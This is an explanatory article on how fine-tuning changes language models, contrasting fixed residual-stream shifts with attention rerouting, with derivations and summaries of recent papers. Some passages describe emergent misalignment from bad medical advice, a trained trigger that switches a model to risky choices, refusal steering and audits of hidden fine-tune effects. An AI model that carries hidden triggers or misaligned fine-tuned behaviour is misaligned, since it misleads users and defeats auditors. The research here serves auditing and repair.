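# Attention-mediated and residual-stream changes in fine-tuned language models: how to tell them apart, and what follows for editing and auditing

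## What does it mean for a fine-tuned behaviour to live in attention or in the residual stream?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to give a model a house style, a skill or a set of rules about what to refuse. It can also have unintended effects. Models trained only on bad medical advice, for example, can become harmful on other subjects as well, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture as the base model it started from (which may itself already be a chat assistant), but somewhat different numbers in its weight matrices. How these differences change the model's behaviour is still an open research question. Much of the work on it distinguishes fine-tuned behaviours that seem to live in the residual stream, the running internal state of the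 model, from those that seem to live in attention, the part of the model that carries information from one word to another.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to, among other things, answer in German whatever language the question is in. Fine-tuning might teach a chat model to do this by adding one vector, meaning roughly "speak German", to its internal state at every token of every text, regardless of what the question says. Or it might change how the model processes the prompt. The answer might then draw more heavily on some words of the prompt than before, or some prompt tokens (the markers that close the user's turn, say) might now hold a signal for German that the answer tokens pick up afterwards. A user can't tell these possibilities apart, because the model answers in German in every case, but someone who wants to remove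 the habit without retraining the model needs to know which one is responsible.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a matrix converts this sum into scores for the next token.

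Two kinds of component, MLP blocks and attention heads, add to the residual stream. An MLP block is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, so it can only transform what a token's vector already holds. Attention heads move information between positions. Qwen2.5-7B, which is often used in this research, has 28 layers with 28 heads in each.

A head has four matrices. From the residual stream $h_i$ at position $i$ it computes a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, and from every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V h_j$. The match between query and key sets how much weight each position gets, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values, after multiplication by an output matrix $W_O$, to the stream at position $i$:

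$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query vector, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block.)

The query-key half of the formula, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines which earlier tokens a head attends to and how strongly, while the value-output half, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what the head then writes into the stream. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which you run the model once, save all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed. Any effect that remains in the second run can't depend on a change in where the heads attend. They worked this out for toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks,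 but the method works for models of any size.

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. To avoid processing the whole prompt again for each new token, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Loos and Eberle point out that in a transformer these cached keys and values are the only route by which earlier positions influence later ones. In the German case, however, the words of the answer also go back into the model as input, so once a reply has opened with "Natürlich", almost any model will carry on in German.

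Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Most experiments in this area instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has close to 17 million entries, while a rank-32 adapter for it has about 262,000. The experimenter chooses which matrices get an adapter.

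A steering vector changes behaviour without changing the weight matrices. It is a fixed vector $s$ added to the residual stream at some layer while the model runs, $h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares training a steering vector to fine-tuning only a single bias vector. One can also remove a direction from the stream by projecting it out, as *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* does with a direction for harmful answers. The steering vector is the pure case of the first story about German, so it is natural to compare other fine-tunes with it.

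### Why "attention or residual stream" is a poor choice of alternatives

The residual stream holds the model's intermediate activations, and attention is an operation on them. Attention heads take their input from the stream and add their output back to it, so any behaviour that passes through a head also passes through the stream, both before and after the head.

Some behaviours can't sensibly be assigned to attention or the residual stream alone, because they depend on both. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models learn what they call induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. A head in the first layer writes information about the previous token into the residual stream at each position. A head in the second layer computes its keys from that stream, so its query for the current token matches the position just after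 the earlier occurrence. The first head thus affects the second through a vector in the residual stream, and that vector changes where the second head attends.

Fine-tuning can produce the same tangle from a very simple change. Suppose it alters a single MLP block, and the only immediate effect is to add a fixed vector $c$ to the residual stream at every position. No attention matrix has changed. In the next layer, though, every query becomes $q_i + W_Q c$ and every key becomes $k_j + W_K c$, and the score before scaling is

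$$(q_i + W_Q c)\cdot(k_j + W_K c) = q_i \cdot k_j + (W_Q c)\cdot k_j + \text{terms that do not depend on } j.$$

A softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the scores it compares, so the leftover terms drop out. The middle term stays. Unless it happens to be the same for every key, the head now spreads its attention differently, and how differently depends on the text in front of it. The values change too. Each $v_j$ gains $W_V c$, and because the attention weights sum to one, the head's output gains $W_O W_V c$, which is again a fixed vector. So a constant addition made outside attention comes out of the next attention layer as another constant plus some rerouting. (Layer normalisation and the encoding of token positions make the algebra messier, and the constant only approximately constant.)

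Experiments don't all agree on how much the rerouting matters. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied vectors added to the queries alone, because a vector in the residual stream disturbs queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once. A vector added only to the queries can act only by rerouting attention, and the rerouting was substantial. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens held 80% of a head's attention, and stronger steering more often moved attention from those tokens to the rest. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that switch a model's refusals on or off, added to the residual stream of three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. When they froze all attention scores at their unsteered values, much as in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, the steering lost only 8.83%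 of its performance. These vectors could reroute attention, but little of their effect depended on it. Much of the effect still passed through the attention heads, by way of the values.

### Three questions in place of one

The question of where a fine-tuned behaviour lives is more useful when split into three: which weight matrices changed, whether the resulting change in activations is the same across inputs, and which pathway carries the effect to the output.

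Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, matrix by matrix, shows where the weights changed. With LoRA, the experimenter decides in advance which matrices can change by choosing where to put the adapters. Loos and Eberle put rank-32 adapters on all the linear matrices in both attention and MLP blocks. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, put theirs only on MLP blocks, in a 12-billion-parameter model. Finding the weight change in the MLP blocks after training only those blocks does not show where full fine-tuning would have put it.

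For activations, the quantity of interest is the difference between the two models on the same text $x$, at the same layer and position:

$$\delta_i(x) = h_i^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_i^{\text{base}}(x)$$

If $\delta_i(x)$ is nearly the same vector for all texts and positions, the fine-tune has produced an additive shift, and a steering vector could replace it. Studies often require only that the direction be constant and let the size vary. In the simplified setting of linear attention and rank-one LoRA changes, *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves that a change to a value or output matrix can only shift the stream along a single direction, whereas a change to a query or key matrix produces shifts whose direction depends on the context.

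Whether the activation difference looks constant, however, depends on the layer and on the texts used to measure it. The vector $c$ in the algebra above is the same everywhere when the MLP block adds it, but one attention layer later the difference already varies with the text. The choice of texts matters because chat prompts all contain the same template tokens, which mark the user's and the assistant's turns. If fine-tuning redirects a head to one of these tokens, the head will retrieve much the same value on every prompt, and the routing change will look like a constant vector until someone tests it on text without those tokens.

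Finding out which pathway carries the effect requires an intervention, because neither kind of comparison shows this. The usual method is patching, which replaces one internal quantity in a run with its value from another run or another model to see whether the behaviour appears or disappears. Freezing the attention scores and copying a KV cache from one model to another are both interventions of this kind.

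A behaviour can come from adding a fixed vector and still work by redirecting attention, as a result from Wang and colleagues shows. They wanted a model that chooses risky options when the prompt contains a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Instead of an adapter, they trained a single vector and added it at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, the model followed the trigger condition with close to perfect accuracy, even though its weights were unchanged and the vector was the same for every prompt. When they restored the base model's queries at the last token in all layers, the trigger stopped working, which suggests that the vector acts through the query-key side of attention. They call this explanation preliminary, and the result covers one task in one model.

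*Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, an exploratory post, reports a different kind of mismatch in a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The adapter sits only on MLP matrices, but a search for a repair, which could choose among 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks, selected 17 heads and no MLP slices. With the base model's outputs for those 17 heads pasted in, a language model acting as judge rated 27 of 36 medical answers safe, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned model and 30 for the base model. The post presents these numbers as a worked example because they come from one training seed and few questions, which seems right. Because pasting replaces each head's whole output, it can't show whether those heads had started to attend elsewhere or were passing on altered content from the same places.

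*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers could skip interventions and find the layers that matter most for a task by looking for those that changed most. The study covered four fully fine-tuned models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, across sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each layer, it measured how far the attention patterns had moved from those of the original model and how much the layer's components contributed to the task. The layers that changed most were largely not the ones that mattered most. Some of this mismatch is to be expected, because the importance score ranks everything the fine-tuned model uses for the task, including mechanisms that the base model already had and that fine-tuning did not need to change. The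 result is still evidence against treating the size of a change as a sign of its importance.

### Two meanings of "attention-mediated"

Every reply to a prompt depends on attention, because the answer tokens can get information from the question only through attention. Calling a behaviour "attention-mediated" is therefore informative only if the term refers to what fine-tuning changed, and studies use it for two different things.

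One kind of change is a routing change, in which the heads distribute their attention differently over the tokens, so the effect on the residual stream varies with the context. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* attributes this change to the query and key matrices, and Luo and colleagues call it attention rerouting.

The other is cache-carried behaviour. The fine-tuned model processes the prompt differently and so stores different keys and values, which affect later tokens through attention. Loos and Eberle use "via the attention mechanism" in this sense when they ask whether a behaviour arises from altered processing of earlier tokens or only while the model generates the answer. For the German habit, the fine-tuned model's cache was largely enough to make the unmodified base model answer in German.

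A behaviour can be either of these, both or neither. With the prompt's cache on one axis and the attention weights of the answer tokens on the other, the possibilities for the German model look like this:

| | Answer tokens attend to different places | Answer tokens attend to the same places |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt's cached keys and values differ** | Altered keys pull attention towards certain prompt tokens | Attention falls where it always did and collects altered values, which favour German |
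| **Prompt's cached keys and values are the same** | Altered queries at the answer tokens pick out different parts of an unchanged prompt | The change arises at the answer tokens themselves, for instance in an MLP block |

Copying a cache from one model to another moves keys and values together, so a successful transfer places a behaviour in the upper row but does not show which column it belongs to. It also does not rule out a fixed vector. A model that adds the same "speak German" vector at every token adds it to the prompt tokens too, which changes their keys and values, so a copied cache carries the vector's effect with it. Loos and Eberle make a similar suggestion, that where copying the cache is enough to move a behaviour, the adapter may in effect have learned a steering signal and stored it in the prompt's tokens. The two accounts of the German model are therefore compatible, because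 one describes the form of the change and the other describes its route.

Anyone who wants to remove or install a behaviour without retraining the model needs to know what form the change takes and where it sits. If the change is one fixed direction, projecting that direction out may be enough to remove it. If it is spread over many heads or varies with the context, the same edit will probably leave much of it behind. In the bad-medical-advice model of *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, removing the best single direction raised the number of safe answers only to 10 of 36. If the behaviour sits in the prompt's cache, another option is to have the base model process the prompt and the fine-tuned model write the answer, though Loos and Eberle warn that this can remove intended safety behaviour as well as unwanted behaviour.

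An auditor has a harder version of the same problem, because they have to find out what a fine-tune did without knowing what to look for. A constant shift is present on any text, so averaging the activation difference over unrelated documents should reveal it. A change that depends on the context may average to almost nothing, or may not appear until the auditor tries the right prompt.

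## When does a weight change add a fixed vector, and when does it redirect attention?

Whether a weight change adds a fixed vector or redirects attention depends largely on which matrix changed. In the simplest case, a rank-one LoRA adapter adds the product $u w^\top$ of two vectors to a weight matrix. For an input $x$, this changes the matrix's output by $u\,(w \cdot x)$, so $u$ sets the direction of the change and $w$ determines its size and sign for each input. The matrices in a layer differ in what happens to this change before it reaches the residual stream.

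### One matrix at a time

The algebra is cleanest in linear attention, a simplified form of attention that uses the raw query-key scores as weights and leaves out the softmax. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves its theorem in this setting. Let $o_j = W_O v_j$ be the value output of token $j$, meaning the vector that the head adds to the stream for each unit of attention it gives that token. Then

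$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, o_j .$$

Suppose fine-tuning adds $u w^\top$ to the output matrix $W_O$. Every $o_j$ becomes $o_j + u\,(w \cdot v_j)$, and the output shifts by

$$u \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)(w \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is a single number that varies with the text, but it always multiplies the same vector $u$. If the change is in the value matrix instead, each value gains $u\,(w \cdot h_j)$, which is then multiplied by $W_O$. The shift is therefore a multiple of $W_O u$, which is a different vector from $u$ but is also the same for every text.

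A change to the query matrix turns $q_i$ into $q_i + u\,(w \cdot h_i)$. The scores change, the value outputs don't, and the shift is

$$(w \cdot h_i) \sum_{j \le i} (u \cdot k_j)\, o_j .$$

Here $u$ appears only inside a dot product with the keys, where it determines which tokens get more attention. The direction of the shift comes from the value outputs of those tokens, so it will generally differ between a recipe and a legal contract. Changing the key matrix gives the same kind of result, $(q_i \cdot u) \sum_j (w \cdot h_j)\, o_j$.

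How different the directions are depends on the texts. Because $k_j = W_K h_j$ and $o_j = W_O W_V h_j$, the query shift is also equal to

$$(w \cdot h_i)\; W_O W_V\, C_i\, W_K^\top u, \qquad C_i = \sum_{j \le i} h_j h_j^\top .$$

The direction depends on the text only through the matrix $C_i$, which records which features of the token vectors have occurred together so far. Two long texts of the same kind will have nearly proportional $C_i$, so the query change will push in nearly the same direction for both. This is one way to understand why, according to *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, the resemblance between a query or key update and a steering vector depends on the input distribution. The theorem has no such condition for value and output updates.

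MLP blocks have no heads, but the same calculation works for them. Current models mostly use a gated MLP, which computes

$$m_i = \phi(W_{\text{gate}} h_i) \odot (W_{\text{up}} h_i), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_{\text{down}}\, m_i ,$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A rank-one change to the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ shifts the output by $u\,(w \cdot m_i)$, always along $u$. A change to $W_{\text{up}}$ shifts it by $(w \cdot h_i)\, W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}} h_i) \odot u\big)$. The gate takes different values at different tokens, so this direction varies too, although no head attends anywhere new. "It isn't a fixed direction" therefore doesn't imply "it is a routing change".

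A fixed direction does not imply a fixed vector, because the factor $w \cdot m_i$ can vary between tokens. It might be 5 at one token, 0 at the next and −2 at a third, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. An adapter can imitate a steering vector only if $w$ lines up with something in its input that hardly varies. This is possible because many language models have a few residual-stream coordinates with very large values that change little from token to token. Wang and colleagues found several tasks on which a steering vector did as well as a LoRA adapter. At the other extreme, $w \cdot m_i$ can be close to zero everywhere except at one word. The behaviour then depends on the input, even though the update has one fixed direction and does not change routing at that layer.

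Two things limit how far these results apply to real adapters. First, adapters usually have a rank of 8 or 32, not 1. A rank-32 change to an output matrix can push in any mixture of 32 directions, and the mixture can vary with the text, though 32 directions are still a small part of a space with several thousand dimensions. Second, the results describe the shift only in the layer where it arises, because even a constant vector redirects some attention in the next attention layer.

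### With the softmax back in

An ordinary head doesn't use its output and value matrices to compute the softmax weights $\alpha_{ij}$, so the results for those matrices still hold. The size of the shift becomes the average of $w \cdot v_j$ (or $w \cdot h_j$ for the value matrix), weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$. If this dot product is the same for every token, the weight change adds the same vector on every text, wherever the head attends.

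A rank-one query change adds $(w \cdot h_i)(u \cdot k_j)/\sqrt{d}$ to the score of token $j$. Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, studies updates of this kind for any rank, and stresses that although the adapter is one stored matrix, the attention distribution it produces is different for each input. If the new weights are $\alpha'_{ij}$, the output shifts by

$$\sum_{j \le i} (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\, o_j .$$

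The differences in brackets sum to zero, because any attention that one token gains must come from the others. So a routing change can only remix value outputs that are already there, and if all the tokens carry the same value output it does nothing at all, however much the attention pattern moves. For small changes the shift is approximately

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,(\Delta s_j - \overline{\Delta s})\, o_j ,$$

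where $\Delta s_j$ is the change in token $j$'s score and $\overline{\Delta s}$ is the average change under the original attention weights. This is a covariance between score changes and value outputs. It vanishes when either is the same for all tokens. In linear attention neither limit holds, because a query change that raises all the scores simply makes the head's output larger.

The softmax also saturates. Raising a token's score by ln 3 triples its weight relative to the other tokens. A token that had half of the attention now has 75%, but one that had 99% now has 99.7%, and the output barely changes. The same adapter can thus have a large effect on one text and almost none on another for reasons that have little to do with their content.

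Adapters usually sit on the query and key matrices together, which adds another complication. The score depends on the product $W_K^\top W_Q$. With a query update $A$ and a key update $B$, this product changes by

$$W_K^\top A + B^\top W_Q + B^\top A ,$$

and the last term is there only when both matrices have changed. Conangla Planes also treats rotary position encoding (RoPE), a common scheme that rotates queries and keys by an angle depending on their positions. With RoPE there is a separate product for every distance between two tokens, so one adapter may raise the score of a word ten places back and lower the score of the same word a hundred places back. In some recent models a single matrix computes both keys and values in certain layers, and there a change meant only for routing alters what the head writes as well.

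### Two tokens, two texts

A small example illustrates the two kinds of change. A head attends equally to two tokens, one of them capitalised. In the first text, the capitalised token has value output $(1, 0)$ and the other has $(0, 1)$, so the head outputs $(0.5, 0.5)$. Fine-tuning then changes the query matrix so that the capitalised token's score rises by $\ln 3$. The attention weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the head outputs $(0.75, 0.25)$, a shift of $(0.25, -0.25)$.

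In the second text, the capitalised token carries $(0, 1)$ and the other carries $(1, 0)$. The head again writes $(0.5, 0.5)$ before the weight change, but now it writes $(0.25, 0.75)$ afterwards, a shift of $(-0.25, 0.25)$. The average shift over the two texts is zero.

Suppose another fine-tune leaves the queries unchanged but adds $u w^\top$ to the output matrix $W_O$, with $u = (0.2, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. If $W_O$ is initially the identity matrix, this adds $(0.2, 0)$ to every value output, and so to the head's output in both texts.

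| | Query change | Output-matrix change |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the first text | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.2, 0) |
| Shift in the second text | (−0.25, 0.25) | (0.2, 0) |
| Average shift | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Length of the shift in each text | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Change in attention (KL divergence) | 0.144 nats | 0 |

The KL divergence in the last row measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the new attention weights from the original ones:

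$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.75} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.25} \approx 0.144 .$$

(The divergence is 0.131 with the two distributions swapped, so the order matters.) Conangla Planes proves that this divergence is at most a quarter of the squared length of the score change, measured after subtracting the part common to all tokens. Here the bound is 0.151, which is nearly tight.

In both texts, the query change moves the head's output further than the output-matrix change does, but its average shift across the texts is zero. Averaging the squared length of the shift would detect the change. Comparing attention patterns would too, but these can change without affecting the head's output. The shift in this example is 0.25 times the difference between the capitalised token's value output and the other token's. If both value outputs are $(1, 0)$, the head's output doesn't change, although the KL divergence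 between the attention patterns is still 0.144 nats. Conangla Planes argues more generally that a divergence between attention patterns doesn't determine the error in a head's output, let alone in the task.

The two shifts in the example point in opposite directions along the same line, so they span only one dimension, the same as for the output matrix. A third text is needed to tell the query change from the output-matrix change by this count. If its capitalised token carries $(1, 1)$ and the other $(0, 0)$, the query change shifts the output by $(0.25, 0.25)$, at right angles to the first two shifts. If every text were like the first, no measurement of the head's output could distinguish the query change from a steering vector of $(0.25, -0.25)$.

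Something close to this last case occurs in trained models. An attention sink is a token that draws most of a head's attention from many positions. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) measured the vectors that one attention layer added at different positions in a text and found that nearly all were multiples of the sink token's value vector. Fine-tuning that sends more attention to such a token can look like adding a fixed vector, for the same reason as a change that redirects a head to the tokens of a chat template. But the measurement only compares positions within one text. Another text may have a different sink token with a different value, so the comparison has to run across texts as well.

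### Routing and writing together

Experiments in *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* agree with its theorem. Trained updates to the value and output matrices moved the activations along exactly one direction, while query and key updates spread the shifts over more directions and had to be larger to produce a comparable change in behaviour. The abstract gives no figures for this difference in size and names no models, so it is unclear whether the difference would persist in a full-sized transformer with softmax attention.

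The algebra at least makes the finding plausible. An output-matrix update can write any vector, including one that no token carried before, whereas a query update can only reweight the value outputs already in the context. If the finding holds in larger models, a large change in $W_Q$ alongside a small one in $W_O$ would be weak evidence that routing mattered more.

Another experiment trained all the attention matrices at once, as most practical fine-tuning does. The paper then used component replay, which the abstract doesn't describe. The name suggests putting the trained updates back into the model a few matrices at a time and measuring what each set does. Query-key routing contributed to the behaviour, and its combined effect with value-output writing was not simply the sum of their separate effects.

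One can see where the interaction comes from by letting both sides of a head change. If the weights go from $\alpha_{ij}$ to $\alpha'_{ij}$ and the value outputs from $o_j$ to $o'_j$, the total shift is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}(o'_j - o_j) \;+\; \sum_j (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\,o_j \;+\; \sum_j (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})(o'_j - o_j).$$

The last sum is the effect of attending more to tokens that have acquired new content. In the first text of the example, if a change to the output matrix adds $(0.4, 0)$ to the value output of the capitalised token only, that change alone shifts the head's output by $(0.2, 0)$. The query change alone shifts it by $(0.25, -0.25)$. Together they shift it by $(0.55, -0.25)$, which is $(0.1, 0)$ more than the sum of the two separate shifts.

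That extra $(0.1, 0)$ comes from the interaction between the two changes, so no unique share of the behaviour is due to routing. An experimenter who adds the query update to the base model will attribute less of the behaviour to routing than one who removes the same update from the fully fine-tuned model. The interaction vanishes and the split becomes unique only when the writing change is the same for every token, as with the $(0.2, 0)$ in the earlier example.

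### How well can steering imitate a weight change?

Steering can be written as a weight change. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats a fixed steering vector as a change to a layer's bias, the constant that some layers add after multiplying by their weight matrix. If the added vector is instead a linear function $Ah$ of the hidden state $h$, the next matrix $W$ computes $W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h$. This is the same as adding $WA$ to the weights, and that update has low rank when $A$ does. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves a similar result for its own steering method, assuming the model is locally linear.

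The opposite direction is harder. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare two small changes to a gated MLP block. One adds $\Delta h$ to the block's input, and the other changes its three matrices. With $g = W_{\text{gate}}h$ and $a = W_{\text{up}}h$, and ignoring terms that are quadratic or higher in the changes, the output moves by

$$W_{\text{down}}\big[(\phi'(g) \odot a) \odot W_{\text{gate}}\,\Delta h \;+\; \phi(g) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,\Delta h\big]$$

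under steering, and by

$$\Delta W_{\text{down}}\, m \;+\; W_{\text{down}}\big[(\phi'(g) \odot a) \odot \Delta W_{\text{gate}}\,h \;+\; \phi(g) \odot \Delta W_{\text{up}}\,h\big]$$

under fine-tuning. The bracketed parts have the same form. They match if some $\Delta h$ satisfies both $W_{\text{gate}}\Delta h \approx \Delta W_{\text{gate}}h$ and $W_{\text{up}}\Delta h \approx \Delta W_{\text{up}}h$. Steering before the block has no counterpart to the term $\Delta W_{\text{down}}\,m$.

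The right-hand sides of these conditions contain $h$, so the $\Delta h$ that satisfies them generally differs from token to token. "Steering" in this equivalence therefore means an adjustment that the model may recompute from its current state, not a fixed vector. In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a blog post on the same work, Adila and Cooper call the conditions really restrictive because they have to hold at every token. They conclude that steering before the MLP can partly imitate changes to the gate and up-projection, but can hardly ever match a full update.

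Steering after the MLP accounts for the missing term, since an adjustment there can in principle reproduce anything the block's weights do. But it misses whatever reaches the residual stream without passing through the MLP, including changes in attention. In a small Llama model, the MLP output was only 40 to 70% as large as each layer's total output. Adila and colleagues therefore put their adapter at the end of the layer, where it acts on the whole residual stream.

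The tests covered four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and six tasks, mostly commonsense and mathematical reasoning. An adapter that computes its adjustment as a low-rank linear function of the state came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. With one fixed vector per layer instead, the average gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points. The largest single loss was on ListOps, a task with long nested lists in which distant tokens matter. Qwen3-4B scored 77.1% there after full fine-tuning, 74.0% with the adapter and 65.3% with fixed vectors. Llama-3.2-1B's scores were much closer, at 66.2%, 65.4% and 64.6%.

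Fixed vectors thus score surprisingly well on tasks, but equal scores don't imply equal mechanisms. Adila and Cooper also examined the exact activation differences between a fine-tuned model and its base, and found that they lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. Yet replacing these differences with the best linear function of the base model's state worked no better than an existing steering method, and sometimes worse. Linear adapters trained directly on the task still do well, presumably because they can reach the right answer through a different internal change.

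Linear steering can't reproduce some weight changes, even in one dimension. Adila and colleagues consider a block that passes its input $x$ along the skip connection and adds a nonlinear feature of it. Suppose the feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The block then maps 1 to 2 and −1 to −1. If fine-tuning doubles the weight on the feature, 1 goes to 3 while −1 still goes to −1. Steering after the block can't copy this by scaling the output, because the first case needs a factor of 1.5 and the second a factor of 1. Adding a fixed vector also fails, since it would have to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Conversely, steering after the block can rescale the skip-connection part of the output, but fine-tuning the feature's weight can't.

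Routing changes pose a more basic problem, as the two-token example shows. The head's original output is $(0.5, 0.5)$ in both texts. An adapter at the end of the layer receives only the residual stream at its own position, so if nothing else differs between the texts, it receives the same vector in both. To reproduce the routing change, it would have to add $(0.25, -0.25)$ in one text and the opposite in the other, but no function, linear or nonlinear, can give two different outputs for the same input. In a real model, other heads and earlier layers usually carry some trace of the difference into the stream, which may be why steering at the end of the layer works as well as it does. Adila and colleagues warn that the equivalence is local and may break down for large changes.

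Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, tried to turn trained adapters into fixed vectors directly. They multiply the adapter by a strength $s$ and compute how fast the residual stream at some layer changes as $s$ increases from zero. This rate of change is a vector that differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it over many prompts. Their error bounds account for the curvature that a first-order approximation ignores and the variation between prompts that averaging discards.

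In the two-token example, curvature causes only a small error. The first-order estimate of the shift is $\pm(0.275, -0.275)$, while the true shift is $\pm(0.25, -0.25)$. The method fails because the shift has opposite signs in the two texts, so the estimates average to zero and the resulting steering vector would do nothing. For the output-matrix change, the method would recover $(0.2, 0)$ exactly.

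The experiments used rank-8 adapters on every projection matrix of three models with up to 7 billion parameters. The adapters were trained to make the models answer in elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language. A classifier judged how often the outputs had the requested style, for each style alone and for combinations. Adding the adapters together reached 78.2% on average. The fixed vectors computed from them reached 42.6%, well above the 30.3% of the best existing steering method. A second version adds correction terms to the adapters, tuned in part so that the vector varies less between prompts. This raised the vectors' average to 46.4%, though nearly all of the gain came from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

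The vectors acted at a single layer and the adapters at all of them, so the gap of more than 30 points combines the effect of using a fixed vector with the effect of using only one layer. The drop was much larger for analogies (from 74.2% to 20.2%) than for bullet points (from 94.3% to 63.5%). One would expect that difference if part of the gap comes from fixing the vector, since a model can switch to bullet points in much the same way whatever the question, but a good analogy depends on what the question is about.

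## Which fine-tuned behaviours are close to a fixed vector?

Fixed vectors reproduced a bullet-point style much better than a habit of answering in analogies, so fine-tuned behaviours evidently differ in how close they are to a fixed vector. Researchers test closeness in several ways, and the tests can disagree. They can compare the activations of the base and fine-tuned models to check whether fine-tuning moved them in nearly the same direction on every text. They can add a vector to the base model and see whether the behaviour appears. They can also remove a direction from the fine-tuned model and see whether the behaviour disappears. A vector that makes a chat model answer in German would pass the second test even if fine-tuning had produced the German answers through a different mechanism.

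### Facts that the training data only imply

The clearest case for a fixed vector comes from out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model acts on something that its training examples imply but never state. Besides the trigger task, Wang and colleagues studied three such tasks in Gemma 3 12B. In the first, the model learns to always pick the risky option, or always the safe one, in made-up scenarios that never label the options, and is then tested on whether it describes itself as risk-taking or cautious. In the second, it learns distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then has to name the city and answer questions about it. In the third, it is trained on inputs and outputs of a Python function with a random six-letter name, then has to describe the function in words or code.

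The adapters had rank 64 and modified only MLP blocks, either in every layer or in the down-projection of a single layer. A single layer was enough, and on the city and function tasks it worked better than adapters in every layer, which hardly generalised to the test questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that these larger adapters overfitted the training set.

To find out what a single-layer adapter was doing, researchers recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens. These were the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about naval history. The cosine similarity between each pair of vectors almost always had an absolute value close to 1, which means the vectors lay along nearly the same line. The adapter could have added much more varied vectors, since a rank-64 change to a down-projection can add any combination of 64 directions.

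However, cosine similarity ignores length and the absolute value ignores sign, so the result supports a fixed direction but doesn't show how much the length or sign of the added vector varies. Wang and colleagues seem to allow for this, because they describe the adapter as "(conditionally)" adding a vector along a single direction.

A stricter test is to extract a vector from the adapter and use it alone. The extracted direction was either the first principal component of the 20 recorded vectors or their average after scaling each to length one. Its strength was set to the adapter's average push along that direction, and it was added to the model unconditionally. On the function task, these extracted vectors could match the adapter in early layers, but the results varied more and generalised less well. Extraction discards any differences in size and sign between tokens. If the adapter pushes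 harder on a function's code name than on the words around it, an average over 20 tokens will be too weak on the name and too strong on the other words. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the finding that the vectors that did best on this task acted only on the code name.

Those vectors did not come from an adapter. Wang and colleagues trained them directly, with all the model's weights frozen, and chose where to add them separately for each task:

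| Task | Best layer for an adapter | Where the trained vector acts | Result on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | 22 | The last token before the answer | As good as the adapter or better |
| Code-named functions | 2 (for 3x + 2) | The tokens of the code name | As good as the adapter or better; extracted vectors do worse |
| Code-named cities | 15 (for Tokyo) | The tokens of the code name | As good as the adapter or better, but only a few middle layers work |

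For functions and cities, this result is weaker than it may look. A vector added only at "City 12345" is itself fixed, but the experimenter places it using a rule that depends on the text. In effect, the vector redefines one name, and an answer several tokens later can use the new definition only by attending to that name.

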